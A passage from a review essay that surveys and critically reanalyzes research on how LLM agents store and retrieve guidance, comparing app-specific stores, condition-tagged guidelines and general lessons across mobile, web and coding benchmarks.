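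| Model | Success | Checklist items completed | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% → 76% | 61.2% → 75.7% | 77.2% → 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 76% → 84% | 73.3% → 79.1% | 85.6% → 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% → 84% | 76.7% → 79.6% | 91.3% → 92.7% |

The last column, which Zhou and colleagues call operator accuracy, is the share of actions that worked and brought the task forward. On this measure, the closest to the Operator's retrieval, the gain shrinks quickly, from 12.9 percentage points for Gemini to 2.8 for GPT-4o and 1.4 for Claude, which already chose the right action nine times in ten. With Claude, the agent even took slightly more steps than its rival, 18.7 against 17.1. All three models date from 2024, and a current model probably needs even less help with apps as familiar as YouTube and Maps.

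Zhou and colleagues report an 11.0% improvement in completion in their abstract, which matches the relative gain over this rival averaged across the three models. The average gain is 7.7 percentage points.

The success rates of 56% and 76% come from only 25 test tasks, so they represent 14 and 19 successes. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −6 to +46 percentage points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison would be more precise, but it requires the outcome of each task. Even in the most favorable case, where Mobile-Agent-RAG succeeded on every task the other agent did and on five more, a sign test would give p = 0.06. The gain in correct actions for Gemini is better supported because it covers roughly 500 actions per agent, although actions within one run are not independent.

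Success is also an odd measure here. A run counts as a success if it ends within 30 steps, the agent does not wrongly judge the task finished, and the agent never repeats an action more than five times in a row. With GPT-4o, 84% of the runs were successes, but the agent completed only 79.1% of the checklist items, so some successful runs must have left items unfinished. The completion rate, which annotators scored on 8 or 10 items per task, is probably a better measure of what the agent got done.

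### What the comparison leaves open

These results show that Mobile-Agent-RAG is a better agent than its predecessor, at least with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not that separate stores are the reason. The new agent has plans to work from, uses records that people have checked, and searches by app, while its predecessor relies on tips it wrote for itself. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement primarily to "accurate human-annotated knowledge", which fits what Xiong and colleagues found about stores of verified and unverified runs. This explanation would apply equally to a pooled store with the same records.

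The experiments do not show whether separating the records by app helps, because none of them searched all 167 records together. The main ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, compared the Operator's retrieval with having no records at all. Without retrieval, the agent made more errors and repeated itself more often, so the records do help. A further ablation removed the module that takes notes during a task and the module that checks each action, which cut success to 20% and 24%.

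The benchmark also favors retrieval of any kind. The tasks within each of its five categories closely resemble one another, and the stores come from the first half of each category. The stored restaurant tasks include finding a ramen place, a hotpot restaurant and a breakfast buffet, and the test tasks include finding a vegan breakfast, a burger restaurant and a dessert shop. The number of stored plans is unclear, because one appendix gives 25 and another gives 50. If there were 50, one for each task in the benchmark, the store would contain solutions to the test tasks. Zhou and colleagues' description of how they split the tasks suggests 25.

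It would take little work to test this directly by running the same agent on the same tasks with the same records, once with the filter and once without. On this benchmark the difference might be small, because the eight apps are mostly unlike one another and only one of them is for notes. Some confusion is still likely. Booking and Tripadvisor both list hotels, so a pooled search for "search for hotels in Boston" could return a record from the wrong app, which would give the wrong location for the search bar. The difference should be larger on a phone with three notes apps and two shopping apps.

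### Exploring an app in advance

Mobile-Agent-RAG gets its knowledge of an app from the tasks that people and agents happen to do in it. *KG-RAG* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a program to explore each app before the agent uses it. In Tomato Novel, a Chinese reading app, reaching the privacy policy means opening "My Profile", then "Settings", then "About Tomato". An agent new to the app might look in several other places first, but it can easily follow a recorded route.

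An automatic tester first taps through the app, for one hour if the app is simple and eight if it is complex, and records which action leads from one screen to another. This produces a graph with screens as points and actions as links. A vision-language model, which can read images, looks at the screens and proposes goals that a user might have. A second language model breaks each goal into m milestones. The program then searches the graph for routes that reach them, and estimates the progress of each candidate route from the model's answers:

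P(k) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), for k = 0, 1, …, m.

P(k) is the probability that the route completes k milestones, zₖ is the model's raw score for the answer k, and T is a constant, normally 1. The most probable k becomes the route's score. The program drops routes with low scores, extends the others by a few steps, and finally stores a short description of the best routes under each goal. When a user makes a request, the agent retrieves the routes whose goals are closest to it.

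KG-RAG with GPT-4 completed 75.8% of 162 tasks in 12 English-language Android apps, and an earlier agent called AutoDroid completed 66.9%. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +19 points, but KG-RAG did at least as well as AutoDroid in every app. AutoDroid also builds a graph of each app, so the comparison is between two ways of using app-specific knowledge, and neither agent mixes knowledge from different apps.

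Guan and colleagues also tested other agents with and without their databases. On HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, the databases raised success from 41.9% to 55.4% for MobileAgent-v2 and from 61.4% to 70.9% for UI-TARS. In the music app QQ Music, MobileAgent-v2 gained 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the models it used. The benchmark's size implies that the app has ten tasks, so this gain would be one or two tasks. UI-TARS's success rate in QQ Music stayed at 90%, but it took 5.2 steps instead of 5.9.

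A database built on a phone also helped with other versions of the same app, raising success from 50% to 90% on the website of the social network Weibo and from 60% to 80% in the desktop version of QQ Music. A website does not have the same layout as a phone app, so coordinates from the phone would be useless there, but the names of menus and the order in which to open them evidently carried over. The tests were again small, but they suggest that for guidance in this form, the app matters more than the particular screen.

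Keeping guidance separate requires exploring every app. On Weibo, success rose from 40% without a database to 50% after one hour of exploration and 70% after four. Another four hours shortened runs but did not raise success further. An unexplored app has no stored guidance, and users switch to new apps often enough that *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tests agents on that change alone. Guan and colleagues suggest that future databases could cover a whole domain, such as shopping, which would cover more apps but keep their guidance less separate.

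### A current model in an unfamiliar app

A small experiment in *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) indicates that, despite the shrinking gains in Mobile-Agent-RAG, strong models may still need app-specific guidance when they have no prior knowledge of the app. Coati is an agent that runs on the phone and writes a manual for each app. It ties the manual to the app's package name and signature, which Android uses to distinguish apps, so the program can identify the open app without relying on a language model. The agent adds a fact to the manual only if the interface supports it, and only after the task has passed a check.

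An agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash had to open a page four menus deep in a test app that was new to the model. Without a manual, it took 14 to 19 steps each time. With one, it explored on the first run and then took 6 or 7 steps in each of the nine later runs. In Google's Messages app, which was already familiar to the model, it took about five steps with or without the manual. These results suggest fairly clearly that a manual helps more when the app is unfamiliar, although they cover only one route in one such app. Smaller models may benefit more too. *UI-KOBE* (2026), which also builds a graph for each app, reports particularly strong gains for lightweight models.

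Coati, like KG-RAG, shows that knowing an app helps an agent operate it, which few people dispute. It is harder to tell whether the agent does worse when the same store also holds knowledge of other apps.

### Switching the filter off

An experiment from November 2026 switches a filter by app on and off, though its store holds facts about the user rather than advice on operating apps. *MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 118 vague requests that make sense only to someone who knows what the user did earlier. In one, the user asks the agent to send a shopping list to Mary Brown in a messaging app without saying that the list is in Joplin, a notes app. The agent has to build a memory from 100 to 800 steps of recorded phone use, find the missing fact in it, and carry out the request.

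Their own system, AppMem, writes memory entries that each state the app, what happened, details such as prices or phone numbers, the time, and whether the user had finished. To answer a request, the agent

1. infers which apps are likely to contain the missing facts,
2. filters the memory down to the entries from those apps,
3. extracts the facts it needs from these entries, and
4. judges whether they are enough to carry out the request.

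If the results are not enough, the agent excludes the apps it has already searched and searches others, for up to three rounds. This corrects a weakness of a strict filter, which would leave an agent that first chose the wrong app unable to try another. For example, a search limited to the messaging app would never find the shopping list.

Liu and colleagues score the agents by success weighted by path length, or SPL:

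SPL = (1/N) Σ sᵢ × gᵢ / max(aᵢ, gᵢ).

N is the number of tasks, sᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 if not, gᵢ is the number of steps a person took, and aᵢ is the number the agent took. An agent that succeeds in twice as many steps as a person gets half the credit, so the score penalizes searching through one app after another. GPT-5.5 scored 15.7% with no history, 57.6% with a running summary of the history, and 66.9% with AppMem.

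The filter contributed little to that score, judging by an ablation with the openly available model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The full system scored 47.1%. Without the first step, so that the agent no longer narrowed the memory by app, it scored 48.5%. The difference is well within what chance would produce on 118 tasks. What the filter did change was the cost: the text that the model processed during retrieval fell from 17,800 tokens per successful task to 6,100. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

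In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues replaced AppMem's retrieval with an ordinary embedding search over the whole memory, and the score fell by 9.6 points for Qwen and 16.4 for GPT-5.5. The loss probably comes from the cruder search and not from pooling guidance across apps. The embedding search returned only three entries and had no step for judging whether they were enough, and the model did just as well without narrowing by app as long as it could read the entries itself.

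The result does not transfer directly to guidance on operating apps. A phone number is the same whichever app it came from, so an extra entry from another app mostly wastes space, whereas an extra tip about the Back button can make the agent lose the user's list. However, every entry in AppMem names its app, and the model evidently handled a mixture of entries labelled this way. In the invented notes apps, the harmful tips in the pooled store did not name their app. An agent working in app B might disregard the tip "in app A, press Back to save". If so, naming the app in each tip would provide much of the benefit of separate stores.

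## The case for attaching conditions to each piece of guidance

Naming the app specifies only part of when a tip applies. The screen and the goal matter too, so tips for the same app can still conflict. Several research groups therefore propose recording the full conditions with each tip and retrieving tips by the agent's current situation.

Since tips with accurate conditions cannot conflict, an agent that received only tips whose conditions it met would see no conflicts, either within an app or between apps. It could also use a tip from another app where the two apps work alike, which a strict filter by app rules out. This is difficult in practice because a program has to infer each condition from a few runs, store it intact, and later recognize whether the agent's situation meets it.

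### How AutoGuide finds a condition

AutoGuide, which Fu and colleagues published in 2024, was the first full version of this proposal. It learns from pairs of recorded runs at the same task, one of which scored higher than the other. From each pair it produces one guideline:

1. The program finds the first step at which the two runs took different actions.
2. A language model reads the part that the runs share, up to that step, and briefly describes the agent's situation there. This description is the context.
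3. The model then reads both runs together with the context and writes a guideline for what to do in it.

One pair of runs diverged at the first step, and the model described the context as "On the Reddit main page". The guideline was that an agent looking for a particular forum should click the "Forums" link, just above "Wiki". The guideline's condition therefore covers both the screen and the goal.

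AutoGuide stores guidelines under the contexts they apply to. A model may describe the same situation in different words each time, so a further prompt checks whether a new context matches one already stored. When the agent attempts a new task, the model describes the agent's current context before each action. If that context matches a stored one, AutoGuide retrieves its guidelines, and if there are more than k, the model picks the k most relevant. If there is no match, the agent gets no guidelines, whereas Mobile-Agent-RAG always returns the closest record, however poor the match.

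AutoGuide, like ExpeL, can miss that the app matters, because two runs in the same app contain no evidence of it. If two runs in notes app A diverged on the editing screen, the model could reasonably describe the context as "editing a note", which would also fit app B.

### AutoGuide against ExpeL

Fu and colleagues compared AutoGuide with ExpeL, which gives the agent every lesson in every situation, and with the same agent given no guidance from earlier runs. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. The WebArena tasks take place on a discussion forum that is a copy of Reddit.

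| Guidance | ALFWorld | WebShop | WebArena forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 30% | 8.0% |
| ExpeL's lessons | 59.0% | 35% | 21.8% |
| AutoGuide's guidelines | 79.1% | 46% | 47.1% |

The advantage over ExpeL was largest on the forum. Fu and colleagues explain that a complex website needs more guidelines, so an agent that receives all of them has more irrelevant ones to read. The gap of 20 percentage points on ALFWorld's 134 tasks is too large to be due to chance.

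In one household task, an agent had to find a bar of soap, and without guidance it chose the wrong item. ExpeL's lessons covered that kind of mistake, but the agent focused on a lesson about specifying an item's number and location, which was irrelevant to its current step. It then reasoned incorrectly and failed. With AutoGuide, the agent saw only the guidelines for its current context and completed the task.

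Irrelevant lessons may also interfere with better advice. In another test, the agent could retry a failed task with notes on what had gone wrong, a method called Reflexion. On WebShop, it completed 51% of tasks with these notes alone, 42% with the notes and ExpeL's lessons, and 57% with the notes and AutoGuide's guidelines. Fu and colleagues suspect that some of ExpeL's lessons conflicted with the notes. The drop with ExpeL fits this explanation, but they did not check individual runs for such conflicts.

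The comparison between the two systems does not isolate the effect of conditions. On ALFWorld, Fu and colleagues copied ExpeL's lessons from its published appendix, so the two sets of guidance came from different runs. They also left out ExpeL's retrieved trajectories. AutoGuide also prompts the model to describe its situation before every action, which might help on its own.

On WebShop, adding only a description of the context raised the agent's success rate from 30% to 36%. Adding only guidelines, which the model selected by reading the run so far, raised it to 37%. With both, the agent reached 46%. Recording contexts therefore raised success by nine percentage points for an agent that already had selected guidelines, though some of that gain probably came from the agent having to describe its situation.

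The number of guidelines made less difference. The success rate on WebShop was 42% with at most one guideline per step, 46% with two, 47% with three and 43% with five. Fu and colleagues think five guidelines led the agent to overthink, but the four-point drop from three guidelines may be due to chance.

All of these agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote the guidelines. Current models need much less help with such tasks, so the size of the gains is mostly of historical interest.

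### Carrying guidelines to another shop

If a guideline's conditions describe a situation rather than an app, the guideline should also work in a new app where the same situation arises. Fu and colleagues took guidelines from WebShop and gave them to an agent in WebArena's shop, which has different pages and actions. The agent completed 20 of 98 tasks (20.4%) with the guidelines and 10 (10.2%) without them.

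Retrieval limited to one app would have found no guidelines here, so the result is evidence against the claim that records from other apps can only interfere. But GPT-4 first rewrote the guidelines to fit the new shop's pages, and the agent without guidelines did not get this help. The two shops also serve the same purpose, and the test did not compare these guidelines with ones from WebArena's own shop.

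### Whether missing conditions cause the harm

AutoGuide's results compare whole systems. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests the premise more directly by measuring the effect of individual lessons. An agent wrote a lesson after each run. The researchers compared the agent's performance with and without that lesson on tasks that required the same behavior and on tasks that looked similar but required different behavior. Many lessons helped on the first kind of task and did harm on the second.

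Tang and colleagues also scored each lesson from 0 to 1 by how explicitly it stated its conditions and exceptions. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, both on the lookalike tasks and on tasks the agent had previously solved. This alone does not prove that the missing conditions caused the harm, since vague lessons may be worse in other ways. But when they added a condition to lessons that were both useful and harmful, many kept most of their benefit and did less harm. They wrote these conditions after looking at the failures and retested the lessons on the same tasks, so conditions written in advance would probably work less well.

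### Attaching a warning about the opposite procedure

A condition can also state what a piece of guidance is not for. This matters most for procedures that share nearly all their words but have opposite effects, such as heating a piece of tin until it melts and cooling it until it solidifies. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that links such procedures, so that retrieving one brings up a warning about the other.

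STRATA tags each stored procedure with its app, operation and object, and it tags each new task in the same way. It scores a procedure n for a task q by

s(q, n) = 0.40 × content + 0.25 × purpose + 0.30 × tags + 0.05 × words.

The content term is the cosine similarity between the task and a description of what the procedure does, and the purpose term is the cosine similarity between the task and a description of when the procedure applies. The last term measures how many words the texts share. The tag term is the number of tags the task and the procedure share, divided by the number of distinct tags across both. If the task is to cool tin, a procedure for cooling tin has a tag score of 1, while one for heating tin shares one tag out of three and scores 1/3, which lowers its total by 0.2. If no procedure reaches a total of 0.35, the agent gets no guidance.

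Since a lower score may not keep the wrong procedure out, STRATA adds contrast edges, which are stored links between two procedures with opposite operations. A fixed list defines two pairs of opposites, heat and cool, and create and delete. When the program retrieves one linked procedure, it also inserts the other, with a prominent warning not to confuse them. The two procedures can involve different objects, because instructions for melting lead can mislead an agent that has to freeze tin.

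Zhu and colleagues illustrate the danger with Hermes, an open-source agent with its own memory. They tested it on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments in which a serious mistake can bring a negative score. On the tasks that required finding a living thing, an agent with no memory succeeded, but Hermes scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. It had retrieved a concrete procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it word for word.

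The contrast edges made a large difference in STRATA itself, here with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Version of STRATA | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast edges | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| Edges placed by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| Edges placed by rule from the list | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

Without the edges, STRATA scored slightly lower on ScienceWorld than the same model with no memory, which scored 80.6. The gain on WebArena was small, as expected, because its websites have few opposite operations. The program placed only two edges there, compared with six in each of the other two environments.

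However, ScienceWorld has only 23 tasks, and scores can range from −100 to 100, so an 18-point rise in the average could come from as few as three tasks. It is also unclear whether the edges would have prevented Hermes's failure, since neither pair on the list concerns finding living things. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people have to supply the list and that the model has to follow the warning. In three tasks built as traps, the agent received the warning and the right procedure every time, but its success also depended on the model.

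The tags matter more than the edges. Removing the tag term lowered the average over all benchmarks by 13.1 points, compared with 6.5 for removing the contrast edges. On the standard test set of AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code, removing the tag term lowered the score from 71.7 to 55.0, slightly below the 56.9 of an agent with no memory. Some of this loss may come from other parts of the system, because STRATA uses the same similarity to decide which procedures to group and which to delete. This result is still the best evidence here that guidance retrieved by topic alone can fail to help, and that a few words on where it applies can make it useful.

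STRATA would still rank the harmful record first in the example of the invented notes apps. Suppose the task is to save a shopping list in app B. The record from app A, to press Back, matches the task's operation and object, while the record from app B, to use the check mark to save meeting notes, matches its operation and app. Each matches two of the four tags, so the tag term is 0.5 for both. If the content and purpose terms both equal the similarities used earlier, 0.91 for app A's record and 0.84 for app B's, and the word term is left out, app A's record scores 0.74 and app B's 0.70. The formula penalizes a wrong app no more than a different kind of note. No warning would appear either, since both records are about saving.

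### When the agent misjudges its situation

Retrieval by context works only if the model describes its current situation correctly. If it describes the editing screen as the list of notes, AutoGuide fetches guidelines for the list. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no standard way to measure the quality of contexts, so how often this happened is unknown.

One reply is to record facts that a program can check instead of descriptions. *RPMS* (2026), a planning system for household tasks, records whether the agent was holding something at the start of each stored sequence of actions. If the agent's hand is empty, the program withholds sequences that began with the agent holding something. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) does something similar for a web agent. Each memory holds the browser's state before the action, the agent's goal and other internal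 state, the action, and the browser's state afterwards. The program retrieves memories whose recorded states resemble the current ones.

Recording the state also removes the need to guess, when guidance is stored, which features will matter. The program must instead decide at retrieval which differences between two states to ignore. This is easy when the state is whether a hand is empty, but harder when two editing screens in different notes apps look almost the same and may still need different actions.

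Another reply is to check again, after retrieval, whether the guidance applies. In *MemHarness* (2026), each lesson comes with the situation it applies to. Before the agent sees the lesson, a language model compares that situation with the present one and either adapts the lesson or rejects it as inapplicable. If the lesson is rejected, the agent relies on its own reasoning. This helps if the retriever made a crude mistake, but the second check also depends on a model's judgment. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can misinterpret a memory's scope even after retrieving the right memory.

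Very simple conditions may accomplish little. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Timely Guidance Before Skill Retrieval*, labeled tips for a coding agent with keywords for their scope and showed only those whose keywords matched the task. The agent completed 84.1% of tasks both with and without this matching. A measure of how early it succeeded rose only from 0.513 to 0.533, well within the variation between runs. However, the pool held at most 12 tips, and a language model had already rejected any that seemed unlikely to help on other tasks, so scope matching had few bad tips left to remove. The result is therefore weak evidence about a large store for many apps.

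### When the condition itself is wrong

A wrong condition can be worse than none, because the agent has a reason to rely on it. Tang and colleagues' system, FGSE, therefore tests each lesson before storing it. It writes the lesson with an explicit precondition and tries it on three groups of tasks: by default, 8 that the lesson should help with, 16 chosen to show whether it applies too broadly, and 16 that the agent can already solve. If the lesson helps but fails on tasks that a narrower precondition would exclude, FGSE narrows the precondition once and tests again. It discards lessons that still fail.

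In one run, FGSE stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected 101 others that had improved results enough on their intended tasks but failed, on average, 22.8% of the tests for overreach. More than a quarter of all the candidates would therefore have passed a check for improvement alone. Without the step that narrows preconditions, success on WebArena fell from 39.8% to 37.1%, and the average on AppWorld fell from 78.8% to 75.4%.

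The tests can reveal a missing condition only if they include a case where the guidance fails. A test task in app B would show that the tip to press Back needs a condition, but the tip would pass if every test came from app A. FGSE draws its tests from solved tasks, variations on the original task, and tasks that a language model invents, so the tests would probably not cover a new app until the agent had used it.

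Conditions can also improve after storage. Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, present DiscernMem, in which each rule has one list of conditions for using it and another for avoiding it. The system is for teams of language-model agents with different roles. After a task, the program repeats the whole task twice, once with only that rule and once with no rules, and takes the difference in score:

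effect = score with the rule − score without it.

If using a rule has a negative effect, a language model checks whether the agent used it outside its stated conditions. If so, the program leaves the rule unchanged and, if it can identify the circumstance responsible, adds it to the list of conditions for avoiding the rule. For example, a sound rule for repairing code may be useless when the fault is in the testing environment, and rewriting the rule would make it worse. If the agent used the rule within its conditions, the model looks for a fault in the rule itself, such as a missing step, and tries to repair it. This check separates misapplied guidance from false guidance, which a simple count of successes and failures cannot do.

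The measured benefit of the conditions is modest. When Hao and colleagues switched off the component that matches rules by role and condition and shows the conditions to the agent, the score fell from 29.15 to 27.40 on planning problems and from 81.35 to 80.20 on writing code. Their model, Qwen3-4B, is small and may have made little use of the conditions.

DiscernMem can also make a lasting mistake. It never removes a condition from the list for avoiding a rule, and that list overrides the other. Hao and colleagues admit that an overly broad entry will keep a good rule out of use, regardless of later evidence. In the notes apps, a single entry against pressing Back "when editing a note" would disable the tip in app A as well as in app B.

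FGSE and DiscernMem both need tasks that a program can repeat and score. Repeating and scoring tasks is easy in a simulation but harder on a user's phone, where the agent cannot send a message twice to find out whether a tip helped.

### When the condition gets lost on the way

Even a correct condition helps only if storage and retrieval preserve it. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemFail* with facts about invented people and animals. One fact was that Amara writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The question was whether she would write one from a seaside resort far from where she grew up. The system retrieved a memory that she writes to the teacher "only during certain visits to places", along with one about her postcard collection. The answering model's response was "maybe", but the correct answer was no.

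Garg and colleagues class this as a failure of retrieval, because the store held enough information elsewhere to recover the condition. The retrieved memory still expressed a condition, but it was missing the word needed to apply it. A tip to press Back "in certain apps" would be similarly unhelpful, because it doesn't name the apps.

In other cases, the condition disappeared when a language model summarized the original text. Thorne, another invented person, builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored memories included the automatons and the chart on which he tracks his motivation, but not the minimum score. All four memory systems often lost the condition when the text spread it over several sentences, and a long run in an app might also spread a condition out this way. Using a stronger model to write the memories generally did not help.

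Storing the original text avoids the need for a summary. In the same tests, a simple system that kept every conversation word for word got its best results on facts with conditions and its worst when the answer required combining several memories. Its long records also took up much more of the prompt. Giving the condition its own field in the same record as the action, as AutoGuide, FGSE and DiscernMem do, takes up less of the prompt and ensures that retrieval returns the two together. A model still has to fill in the field, and it could write a vague condition such as "certain apps" there too.

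Sometimes the model received the full condition and still didn't apply it. One model was told that a dog named Nacho barks at passersby from the upstairs balcony, and that he was now downstairs. It predicted that he would probably go up and start barking. But Garg and colleagues found such mistakes rare. On most of their tasks, a model that received the full condition applied it correctly, at least when it only had to answer a question.

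## The case for general lessons that hold across apps

A lesson that is right in every app doesn't need a condition stating which apps it applies to, so that condition can't be lost in a summary or misjudged at retrieval. Two such lessons cannot conflict, just as tips with accurate conditions cannot. General lessons also let an agent apply what it learned in one app to others, including apps it has never used, for which a store divided by app has no lessons.

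However, a general lesson must be correct across apps, not just worded generally. Removing app A's name from the tip to press Back to save a note makes it sound general, but it is still wrong in app B. To make it correct in both apps, a distiller has to change the action too, for example to checking that the note appears in the list before moving on. With that lesson, an agent that pressed Back in app B would notice that the shopping list was gone and could type it again. But the lesson leaves out tapping the check mark, which would have prevented the loss.

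### Carrying memories between kinds of coding task

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested general lessons on coding agents, which type commands and edit files. They used six benchmarks: short competition problems (LiveCodeBench), exercises in several programming languages (Aider Polyglot), real bugs in existing projects (SWE-bench Verified), command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2), scientific computing (ReplicationBench) and machine-learning research (MLGym-Bench). For each benchmark, the store held only memories from the other five, so the agent had no records from the domain it was working in.

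A language model turned each earlier run, successful or not, into a memory in one of four formats. Before a new task, the program retrieved the three most similar memories and put them in the prompt. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, the results were:

| Format | What the memory contains | Solved in at least one of three attempts | Solved per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 52.3% | 43.5% |
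| Trajectory | All commands and their outputs | 53.4% | 43.8% |
| Workflow | A goal and reusable commands for reaching it | 53.8% | 44.9% |
| Summary | What the agent did and why it worked or failed | 54.6% | 45.1% |
| Insight | A short general lesson that names no specific files | 56.0% | 45.4% |

All four formats helped on average, and the more abstract ones helped more. Kim and colleagues emphasize a gain of 3.7 percentage points for insights, but that is when the agent gets three chances. Per attempt, the gain is 1.9 points, and insights beat summaries by only 0.3. The published rates imply about 490 tasks, so 3.7 points is 18 tasks, seven of them from ReplicationBench. Two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder, gained 2.0 and 1.2 points per attempt with insights, so the benefit is small but appeared in all three models.

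Insights from other benchmarks also did better than ReasoningBank, which learned from the same benchmark as the test. Given three attempts, the agent solved 63.0% of tasks on three of the benchmarks with the insights, 60.1% with ReasoningBank and 58.4% with no memory. But ReasoningBank had 97 memories and the other store had 431, and Kim and colleagues found that larger stores helped, so the result doesn't show that experience from other benchmarks is better than experience from the same one.

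### Why abstraction might help

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 read the runs in which the agent succeeded with the insights after failing without them, to find out how the insights had helped. Knowledge of particular algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit. Most of the rest came from working habits, such as inspecting code before editing it, writing a small test, and keeping to the required output format. Kim and colleagues conclude that these habits carry over between domains, while the details of an unrelated task distract the agent.

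In one failed run, an agent exploring a codebase was distracted by a trajectory in its prompt from a machine-learning task about predicting house prices. It modeled its first steps on the recorded commands, although they belonged to a different project, and ended with an error. The trajectory also included a command that had failed in the original run because a library rejected one of its arguments. In another run, an agent applied a workflow for writing R files to a C++ project and overwrote the existing files without checking their structure.

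Insights can mislead too. One insight was to check that the necessary data and model files exist before starting an expensive experiment. An agent that had to fully train a navigation program misused this sound advice to justify doing only a short trial run, and failed. Kim and colleagues attribute such failures to poor retrieval and poor adaptation. But when they had a language model choose among the retrieved memories or rewrite them for the task, the agent solved fewer tasks than with a plain similarity search.

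They also compared insights by how specific they were, measured by how well a language model could guess the original task from each one. On three benchmarks, the agent solved 53.4% of tasks per attempt with the least specific 30% of insights and 52.3% with the most specific 30%. It solved 51.5% with no memory and 54.3% with the full set. The 1.1-point difference favors general insights, as expected, but it is small, and the least specific insights alone did no better than the full set.

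The theoretical argument splits the embedding of a memory m into a part that is useful in any domain and a part specific to its own:

e(m) = z_inv + z_sp, with A = |z_inv|² / (|z_inv|² + |z_sp|²).

A is the level of abstraction, from 0 to 1. The usefulness of m for a new task x is then taken to be proportional to

⟨e(x), z_inv⟩ − ⟨e(x), z_sp⟩,

where the brackets denote the inner product. Kim and colleagues prove that the expected benefit rises with A. But they assume that specific details act as noise in a new domain, which is most of what the proof was meant to establish. The formula also has no penalty for vagueness, so the ideal memory would contain no specifics at all.

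### Whether general lessons are too vague

The main objection to general lessons is that they are vague. Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning How to Remember* that detailed memories fit the old environment too closely, while overly abstract ones "lack actionable guidance". The gain of 1.9 points per attempt gives the objection some support. Part of that gain may also come from something other than the lessons' content, because Kim and colleagues did not test irrelevant text in place of the lessons. Zhao and colleagues did run that test with ReasoningBank.

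But a lesson can apply widely and still be specific about what to do. In one successful run, an agent repairing Django, a large web framework, used an insight from a competition problem, which was to check a fix with a short test written directly on the command line. The agent had failed at the same repair without the insight. In the pair model, that lesson has a broad condition and a precise action, while Mobile-Agent-E's advice to "use a systematic approach" has an equally broad condition but hardly any action.

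Lessons of the first kind are probably harder to find for apps. All six coding benchmarks used the same agent program and a command line, so a command learned in one often worked in another. Some of the useful insights concerned the program's rules for submitting an answer. Apps on one phone share an operating system, but each has its own screens and buttons. The coding experiments are therefore better evidence that an agent can reuse its knowledge of a shared environment than that it can use general advice to operate an unfamiliar app.

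### Instruction files for every task

Many software projects include a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent reads at the start of every task. Because the file's advice has to suit any task in the project, it is a useful test of general guidance, although much of the advice is specific to that project.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested instruction files with four coding agents. They used 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically significant. The model-written files also raised the cost per task by 20 to 23%.

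The advice in the files changed what the agents did without making them more successful. The agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also searched more files and ran more tests, which explains the higher cost. However, *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that coding agents follow some kinds of instructions consistently and others almost never.

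Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same in 288 runs on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 53.3% with no file and 55.6% with one. OpenAI's Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With so few tasks, the study could have missed a real effect of several points. Khatri also examined runs that narrowly failed and found that they failed because the agents had designed or written the code badly, not because they lacked a fact about the project. One file warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about a quarter sooner, apparently because of the warning.

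Results from other studies are mixed as well. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites one that found instruction files shortened runs, and another that lists conflicting instructions among six common faults in such files.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. They chose 58 bug-fixing tasks that Claude Code solved in one or two of three trial runs. Claude Code then solved 50.0% of them with no rules, and 63.8% with either a hand-written set of good practices or rule files drawn at random from public projects. Rules for the wrong field of programming did about as well as rules for the right one. Zhang and colleagues infer that having rules makes the agent more careful, whatever their content.

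The benefit is doubtful, though. They compared all seven sets of rules with a single round of runs without rules, so bad luck in that round would make every set look good. In another of their experiments, the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules, averaged over three rounds, and only two of the seven sets beat that figure.

Zhang and colleagues also removed rules one at a time from a set of 18. The three rules whose removal noticeably lowered success were all prohibitions, such as not restructuring unrelated code, and the four whose removal raised it were all positive instructions, such as handling edge cases. The test covered 35 tasks, so this result is only suggestive. If it holds, prohibitions would suit a shared store well, because an agent can obey two of them at once unless together they rule out every useful action.

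### Skill files and the value of detail

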